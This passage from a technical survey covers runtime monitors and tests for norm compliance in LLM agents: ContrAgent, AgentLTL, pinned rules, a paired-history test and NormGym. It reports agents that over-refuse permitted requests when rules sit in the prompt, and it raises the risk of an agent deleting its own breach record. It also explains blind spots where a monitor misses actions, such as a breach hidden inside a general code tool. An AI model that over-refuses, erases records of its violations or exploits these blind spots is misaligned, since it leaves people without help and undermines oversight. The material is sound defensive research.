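| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

Putting the rules in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted requests, and the problem grew with the number of rules. With ten or more rules, the agent completed only 18% of permitted requests, while ContrAgent stayed at 77% or above. Two of the researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent was developed from, so an independent replication would be useful.

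The extra time is far less than Agent-C's, but the two teams used different models, tasks and computers. Part of the difference may come from the design, since Agent-C runs a solver on the trace at every call.

A guarantee that has failed beyond repair acts as a latch. Blocking avoids this for forbidden calls, because the monitor removes a rejected call from its history. But the monitor can't remove a door opening that has already happened, such as when the nurse steps out as the door opens. Norm 1 then stays failed for the rest of the session, so norm 2 needs its own contract, and the designer has to decide how the monitor treats later calls under norm 1.

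### AgentLTL

The third monitor, Elkoussy and Perez's AgentLTL, uses temporal logic with variables, so a rule can require the agent to later close each file it opens. This would suit the strict version of norm 2, in which each opening needs its own report, because the rule can match each report to an opening by entry number. The monitor stores each call's tool name, arguments, result and position, along with totals such as the number of calls.

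The example rule "every search must eventually lead to a citation" shows a limit that all such monitors share. No single call breaks the rule, because the citation could still come later, so AgentLTL checks such rules only at the end of the session. A monitor can't enforce a duty with no deadline by blocking a call, which is a reason to tie the report to the next handout, as norm 2 does.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of workflow built from simple arithmetic tools, with 360 runs per model in each setting. They scored each run from 0 to 1 by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. In the first setting, a monitor only watched, and the average score across models was 0.76. In the second, the monitor blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let the call through if the model repeated it unchanged. The average rose to 0.85, and five of the seven models improved. In the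 third, the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and the average fell to 0.75.

Models rarely insisted on a blocked call, so a warning at the right moment was usually enough. Ending the run prevented them from correcting their mistakes, which is a reason to tell robot B to find a nurse instead of shutting it down. Warnings also made runs longer, because some models kept working when they would otherwise have stopped too early. Two strong models did slightly worse with warnings, and Elkoussy and Perez say they can't yet explain why.

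### What a monitor outside the model cannot see

These monitors have a complete record of the tool calls, but not of the whole session. In the customer-service tests of Agent-C, some actions need the customer's approval, which is given in conversation. Kamath and colleagues added a tool solely to record this approval in the trace. The agent calls the tool, so if it mistakes something the customer says for approval, the trace will contain an approval that nobody gave, and the monitor will correctly apply the rule to a false record. A report to a nurse raises the same problem. The monitor can register that robot B sent a message, but it can't determine whether the nurse understood that the cabinet had been open.

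For the same reason, ContrAgent can't check rules about meaning. It can search the model's replies for a pattern of words, but it doesn't interpret them. Xiao and colleagues ran it on 571 recorded sessions, and it detected 87% of the unsafe ones. The ones it missed were unsafe because of what the agent's words or actions meant, not the order of its calls.

A very general tool also hides what the agent does with it. If robot B's model can write and run programs, the monitor may record only "ran a program", even though the program opened the cabinet. The designer then has to put the check at the cabinet's controls.

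The world can also change between the check and the action. Agent-C assumes that nothing else alters the state of the tools, but nurses can enter or leave a ward at any time. Finally, the trace starts empty in every session, so the designer has to load any outstanding duties from the previous one.

### Pinned text and notes files

A simpler remedy for compaction is to *pin* the text that must be kept. The harness stores a copy outside the session and inserts it word for word after every compaction. In Chen's experiment, pinning the rule reduced violations from 30% back to 0% and used about 47 tokens. Pinning did not make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule somewhere in the full session text. Placing the rule in the system message, the fixed instructions that many harnesses exempt from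 compaction, worked equally well.

Pinning suits rules because rules stay the same. A record changes, so something has to rewrite the pinned line when the robot breaches norm 1 and again when it reports. If nothing clears the line "you owe a report", it becomes a latch, and the robot will keep reporting the same opening after every compaction.

The agent could keep its own record in a notes file, which compaction doesn't touch because it is on disk. But the agent has to recognise the breach and write it down at the time, then reopen the file at the right moment, when its summary may no longer mention that the file matters. The agent also may not use the information it has stored. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested a form of compaction that saves the complete earlier text to a file, and on task performance it did not consistently beat an ordinary summary. An agent that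 can edit its notes can also delete the record of a breach, which is the same temptation as letting a robot clear its own bit. A file that the agent can add to but not change removes that temptation, but the agent may still fail to record the breach.

| Where the record is | Who updates it | Effect of compaction | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session text | The harness adds every call | A summary may drop it | The model overlooks the breach or copies it |
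| Pinned line | The harness, if it has a rule for doing so | None | The line stays after the robot has reported |
| Notes file | The agent | None on the file, but the agent may forget to open it | The agent never writes the entry, or deletes it |
| Outside monitor | The monitor, at every tool call | None | The breach does not pass through a tool |

Pinning and monitoring work best together. A monitor that only blocks calls would not stop robot B until it reached the bedside. If the monitor also supplies the pinned line, the record is in the model's context early enough for it to report on the way. The line could be "At step 40 you opened cabinet 2 with no nurse present. Report this to a nurse before you hand out medicine." This line repeats the rule along with the event, so the model doesn't have to find norm 2 elsewhere in the text. The monitor removes the line when a nurse confirms the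 report.

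## Testing whether an agent tracks its past violations

A pinned line includes robot B's breach in the language model's input at every step, but the model may still hand out the medicine. The *paired-history test* turns the earlier argument about two histories into an experiment. A tester brings the same agent to the same bedside twice, once after an unreported breach and once without one, and compares what it does.

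### A good average from an agent that ignores its past

Suppose three agents each work 1,000 ordinary shifts with one bedside decision per shift, and 20 of those shifts include an unreported breach. A tester also runs each agent through 100 pairs. Let $w_1$ be the share of runs with a breach in which the agent withholds the medicine, and $w_0$ the share of runs without one in which it does so. The score is

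$$D = w_1 - w_0.$$

A perfect agent scores 1, and an agent whose history makes no difference scores 0.

| Agent | Hands over, nothing owed | Hands over, report owed | Violations in 1,000 ordinary shifts | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the record | 97 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 19 | 0.02 |
| Uses the record | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Never hands anything out | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 | 0 |

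The agent that ignores its record complies with norm 2 in 98.1% of ordinary shifts because it seldom owes a report, but when it does owe one, it breaks the norm 95% of the time. The idle agent has the lowest violation rate of the three, although 980 patients go without medicine they should have had. A tester should therefore publish $w_1$ and $w_0$ along with $D$. With 100 independent pairs, the margin of error is about 0.05 for the first agent and 0.08 for the second, so even a small test is enough to distinguish them.

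### Building the pairs

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the agent until just before it opens the cabinet, and save the simulator, the session text, any notes files and the monitor's entries.
2. Make two copies. In one, a nurse stands beside the robot as it opens the cabinet. In the other, nobody does.
3. Replay the same actions in both copies up to the bedside, and check that the present observations match.
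4. Let the agent choose, and note whether it hands over the medicine, turns back to report or does something else.
5. Repeat this from many different shifts.

The robot cannot report on the way when the test replays fixed actions. A second version of the test therefore lets the robot act freely after the opening and checks whether it reports before its first handout. A temporal-logic checker such as AgentLTL can score these runs.

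Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran a similar test on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. It received an announcement when a file's lock changed, but the announcement did not include whether the file was now locked. They made two branches from each of 150 saved histories per model, differing only in whether the latest observation announced a change. Their score also runs from −1 to 1, and is positive if the agent's action follows the new state of the lock. Agents that kept notes but acted without fresh reasoning scored 0.07 and 0.11. Reasoning before the action raised these scores to 0.33 and 0.31. Part of the remaining shortfall from 1 is harmless, since Qwen3.5-9B often checked a lock before moving anything. The change came immediately before the decision, so a test of norm 2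 has to place the breach much earlier in the history.

The tester should score actions, not answers to questions. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B could almost always say correctly whether a file was locked if the lock hadn't changed since it was last stated. Yet 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved files that were last described as locked and whose locks hadn't changed since. Robot B might likewise say that it owes a report while handing over the tray.

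Decisions from the same shift tend to be similar, so 100 pairs from ten shifts provide less evidence than 100 pairs from 100 shifts. Mouseli and Moayedi account for this by resampling whole episodes when they calculate margins of error.

### Control pairs

A positive score shows that the agent responds to its history, but it may be responding to something the norm doesn't cover. For example, a robot that withholds medicine after any past fault would get a perfect score on the main pairs.

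*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) tested eight small models on decisions such as how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. Each decision followed a description of the character's good, neutral or bad conduct in an unrelated matter. The most sensitive model was 15.4 percentage points more likely to make the most honest or generous choice after good conduct than after bad. In three models, even another person's conduct shifted the choice.

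The agent's own correct decisions can also mislead it. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents queues of ten items. The seventh item was always off limits, for instance a file under a legal hold. The third was either an ordinary file or one whose hold had been lifted, and the agent was free to delete it in both cases. In the most affected model, deleting a formerly held file raised violations on the seventh item from 84 to 813 in 1,536 runs. They report the effect in all 13 models they tested, though in two it could be due to chance. Their main results use the sampling settings that produced each model's largest effect.

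Changing the agent's earlier deletion to a decision to skip the file made the agent more likely to skip the seventh item as well. Agents seem to repeat their earlier actions, so both branches of a pair should contain the same actions by the agent, including the opening one.

For norm 2, the tester needs at least three kinds of control pair, and the robot's behaviour at the bedside should not differ within any of them:

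- an opening beside a nurse, compared with no opening
- a past breach of an unrelated norm, compared with none
- another robot's unattended opening, compared with none

### Delay, repetition and repair

Once the basic pairs work, the tester can change the history in ways that target particular faults.

| Variant | History before the bedside | Norm 2 requires the robot to | Fault if it does otherwise |
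|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Breach 5, 50 or 150 steps earlier | Withhold | The record fades or drops out of the context |
| Repair | Breach, then report | Hand over | The record is a latch |
| Reversed order | Report, then breach | Withhold | Any earlier report counts |
| Repetition | Two breaches, then one report | Hand over | The record counts openings separately |
| Breach of norm 2 | Breach, then a forbidden handout | Withhold | The handout cancelled the debt |

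Plotting $D$ against the delay helps show where the agent loses track of the breach. If the agent sees only its last ten steps, $D$ should collapse once the breach is more than ten steps old. If compaction causes the loss, $D$ should drop wherever the harness shortened the text. Tests with very short delays show little, as with the Pac-Man players, whose penalty was due on the next move.

Longer episodes can also change which kind of memory matters. In Mouseli and Moayedi's task, keeping earlier reasoning in the text made little difference over eight turns if the agent also did new reasoning. Over sixteen turns, keeping the earlier reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

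The tester can also use repetition to check whether opening the cabinet unattended once makes the robot more likely to do it again, as it would if the second violation carried no further penalty. For this test, the tester places the robot at the cabinet instead of the bedside.

Results for repair may not carry over from one model to another. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied agents that could apologise between rounds of a game, and reported that Claude's decisions to apologise depended strongly on earlier apologies, while Gemini's depended mainly on the current outcome. The evidence is a statistical association, so paired histories would be a stronger test.

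### Deleting and corrupting the record

An agent can pass all these variants without using its record, for example by rereading the session text. To check whether it uses the record, the tester changes the record and leaves the history alone. The tester runs each of the two histories once with a record that shows "report owed" and once with a record that shows "nothing owed", which makes four runs. If the robot's choice follows the record in all four, the record controls its behaviour.

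Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, provide a protocol for changing stored records. They start from isolated copies of one saved memory, so that no test affects another, and specify the expected result before each run. Applied to robot B, it has three parts:

- **Update.** The tester adds "reported to a nurse at step 60" to the entry. The robot should hand over the medicine.
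- **Deletion.** The tester removes the entry. The robot should act as if it owed nothing, unless its design tells it to assume the worst when a record is missing.
- **Unrelated change.** The tester edits an entry about a patient's glass of water. Nothing should change at the bedside.

If the tester can see which entries the agent retrieved, Meng and colleagues' method also distinguishes two causes of failure. Either the right entry was missing or ranked below an outdated one, or the agent had it and still acted wrongly. Better retrieval would fix only the first problem.

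A test that only deletes an agent's record of violations can mislead about whether the agent uses the record's content. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested agents that learn from stored summaries of earlier tasks. In one system that stored only summaries, removing them lowered success on all four kinds of web task, but corrupting them or replacing them with meaningless symbols made almost no difference. The agents apparently benefited from having some text there, regardless of its content. These summaries were advice on how to do tasks, and agents might make more use of the content of a violation record, but a tester should still try a false record as well as a missing one.

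The false record has to be plausible. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, corrupted the daily transcripts that an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 used to rewrite its memory. The agent recognised random text and left it out, but it stored plausible wrong details as fact, even when another part of the transcript contained the right ones. It then answered 40% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 75% without corruption. For robot B, the tester should change "no nurse present" to "nurse present" instead of scrambling the line.

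An agent can have a correct record and still act wrongly. Mouseli and Moayedi placed an accurate table of every lock just before Qwen3-8B's decision. The share of its attempted moves and deletions that targeted a locked file fell from 49% to 32%, compared with 6% when the model reasoned for itself. They also gave the model reasoning written for a different history, in which a locked file was unlocked, and the model moved that file in 43 of 114 cases. So if an agent reasons before acting, the tester should check whether the breach appears in its reasoning as well as in the record.

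### NormGym

No large benchmark yet runs the full paired-history test. The closest is probably *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which was built to test whether agents can learn unfamiliar norms. A newcomer enters a small simulated community, such as a café, that enforces a hidden norm. Most of the other agents follow the norm, but at least one breaks it while the newcomer is learning, so that the newcomer can observe sanctions. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't know them from training. The environment lets agents break a norm, but any agent that does is marked with a red X for one step.

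The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm from its own sanctions and the behaviour of the others. Its context contains the last ten steps and what Li and colleagues call a persistent record of observed violations, but this record holds at most five older sanctioned steps, so a sixth replaces the oldest. After the learning phase, the newcomer keeps its final written belief about the norm and plays new episodes of up to 100 steps. It achieves *joint success* only if it completes both of its goals without a violation.

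Li and colleagues arranged the test episodes so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. A planner that ignored the norms completed every task but had a joint success rate of zero, because joint success requires both reaching the goals and complying with the norms. Idle agents also fail this measure. When Li and colleagues penalised a simple reinforcement learner for violations and collisions, its task success fell from 100% to 10.7%, and it spent more than half of its steps waiting.

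Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven language models, with a joint success rate of 55.3% in the familiar layout and 51.3% in new ones. The table shows results for the familiar layout, including a condition in which GPT-5.6 Sol was told the norm.

| Family | Norms | What the verdict depends on | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, norm known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | The place entered | 69% | 69% | 100% |
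| Procedure | 11 | Direction, turn number or the agent's own past | 48% | 45% | 85% |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at a counter | 67% | 21% | 92% |
| Allocation | 11 | Who is using a shared resource, or in what order | 30% | 48% | 85% |
| All | 50 | | 55% | 44% | 91% |

Knowing the norm raised GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success from 44.0% to 90.7%. About five sixths of its failures therefore came from not knowing the norm, and the rest from failing to follow it. The models learned mostly from their own mistakes. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that a certain kind of move was forbidden. It saw other agents make that move 173 times without a sanction, but revised the belief only after it received a sanction itself.

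The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on access (100%) and procedure (85%) with the norm known doesn't show that having to remember lowers its success. Only four of the 11 procedure norms depend on the agent's own past. Three limit how many turns in a row it may move, and the fourth lets it sit down only after visiting a marked zone. The others depend on position or on the turn number, such as whether it is even. GPT-5.6 Sol failed five of its 33 procedure episodes, and 12 of the 33 involved the four history-dependent norms. Its success rate on those 12 could be anywhere from 58% to 100%, depending on how many of the five failures were among them. It also scored 85% on allocation, where no norm depends on the agent's own past.

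To apply the limits on consecutive moves, an agent needs at most the last three steps, which always fit in its context. A visit to the marked zone draws no sanction, so it can drop out of the context after ten steps. An agent that then refuses to sit down may be reasoning correctly from an incomplete context, unless its recent reasoning mentions the visit.

None of NormGym's 50 norms is triggered by a past violation, and any violation makes joint success zero for the whole episode, so NormGym doesn't measure what an agent does after breaking a norm. A small extension could measure this by having the community require anyone who has received a red X to visit the marked zone before sitting down. The X disappears after one step, so a sanctioned newcomer and an unsanctioned one would soon look alike. Both could be told the norm so that they wouldn't have to learn it, and scoring would have to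 continue after the first violation.

### What existing logs allow a monitor to judge

Testers might hope to search existing logs of agent runs instead of running new experiments. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined how much can be checked from such logs. They used MonPoly, a program that checks timestamped events against rules in temporal logic, and their own implementation of the same rules. The logs came from three security benchmarks: 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 483 from STAC and 571 from R-Judge.

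The general rules required approval before any risky action, such as deleting a file or sending money. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action, including those in 29.3% of ordinary runs. A list of risky tools would have flagged the same actions.

Two history-dependent rules could be checked properly. One allowed a payment only if the payee had appeared in earlier account data, and the other allowed an email only if the recipient had appeared in an earlier directory entry. In banking, the number of ordinary runs flagged fell from 11 of 25 under the general rule to 6, and in office work it fell from 7 of 46 to 5. Across many models, 112 verdicts on ordinary runs changed, all from flagged to clear. Kekatos and colleagues call this statistically significant, but a narrower rule can only remove flags, so no verdict could have changed in the other direction.

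Most other rules about the past lacked the necessary information:

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Timestamps | None | None | None |
| State before and after | None | None | None |

MonPoly could not check a rule such as "export data only within 24 hours of consent" without timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to demonstrate the check.

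Adding an approval field would not fix AgentDojo, because the user sends only one message, at the start, and can never approve anything. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with about seven user messages per run, the user gives permission before a change in 52.5% of runs. A test of norm 2 similarly needs a nurse the robot can reach.

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, state before, state after, and how far the source can be trusted. These fields would be enough for norm 2 if the state includes who was present. The paired test would still be needed even with a complete log, because shifts with a breach may differ from other shifts in many ways, such as being busier.

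The monitor needs testing too. An early version of Kekatos and colleagues' software treated a call to any tool with "ack" in its name as an acknowledgement, and therefore as an approval. Two tools for managing users of the messaging service Slack had "slack" in their names, so 595 calls to them each counted as an approval and suppressed every later check in the same run.

Paired histories can catch this kind of error. Kekatos and colleagues made small changes to artificial logs, such as moving a consent just outside its time limit, which should change the verdict, or adding an irrelevant event, which should not. MonPoly gave the expected verdict in all 780 cases. The researchers wrote these logs to fit the rules, so the result confirms only that MonPoly applies its rules correctly. A tester should still run such a check before testing robot B, because a monitor that wrongly clears a breach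 would make a forgetful robot look compliant.
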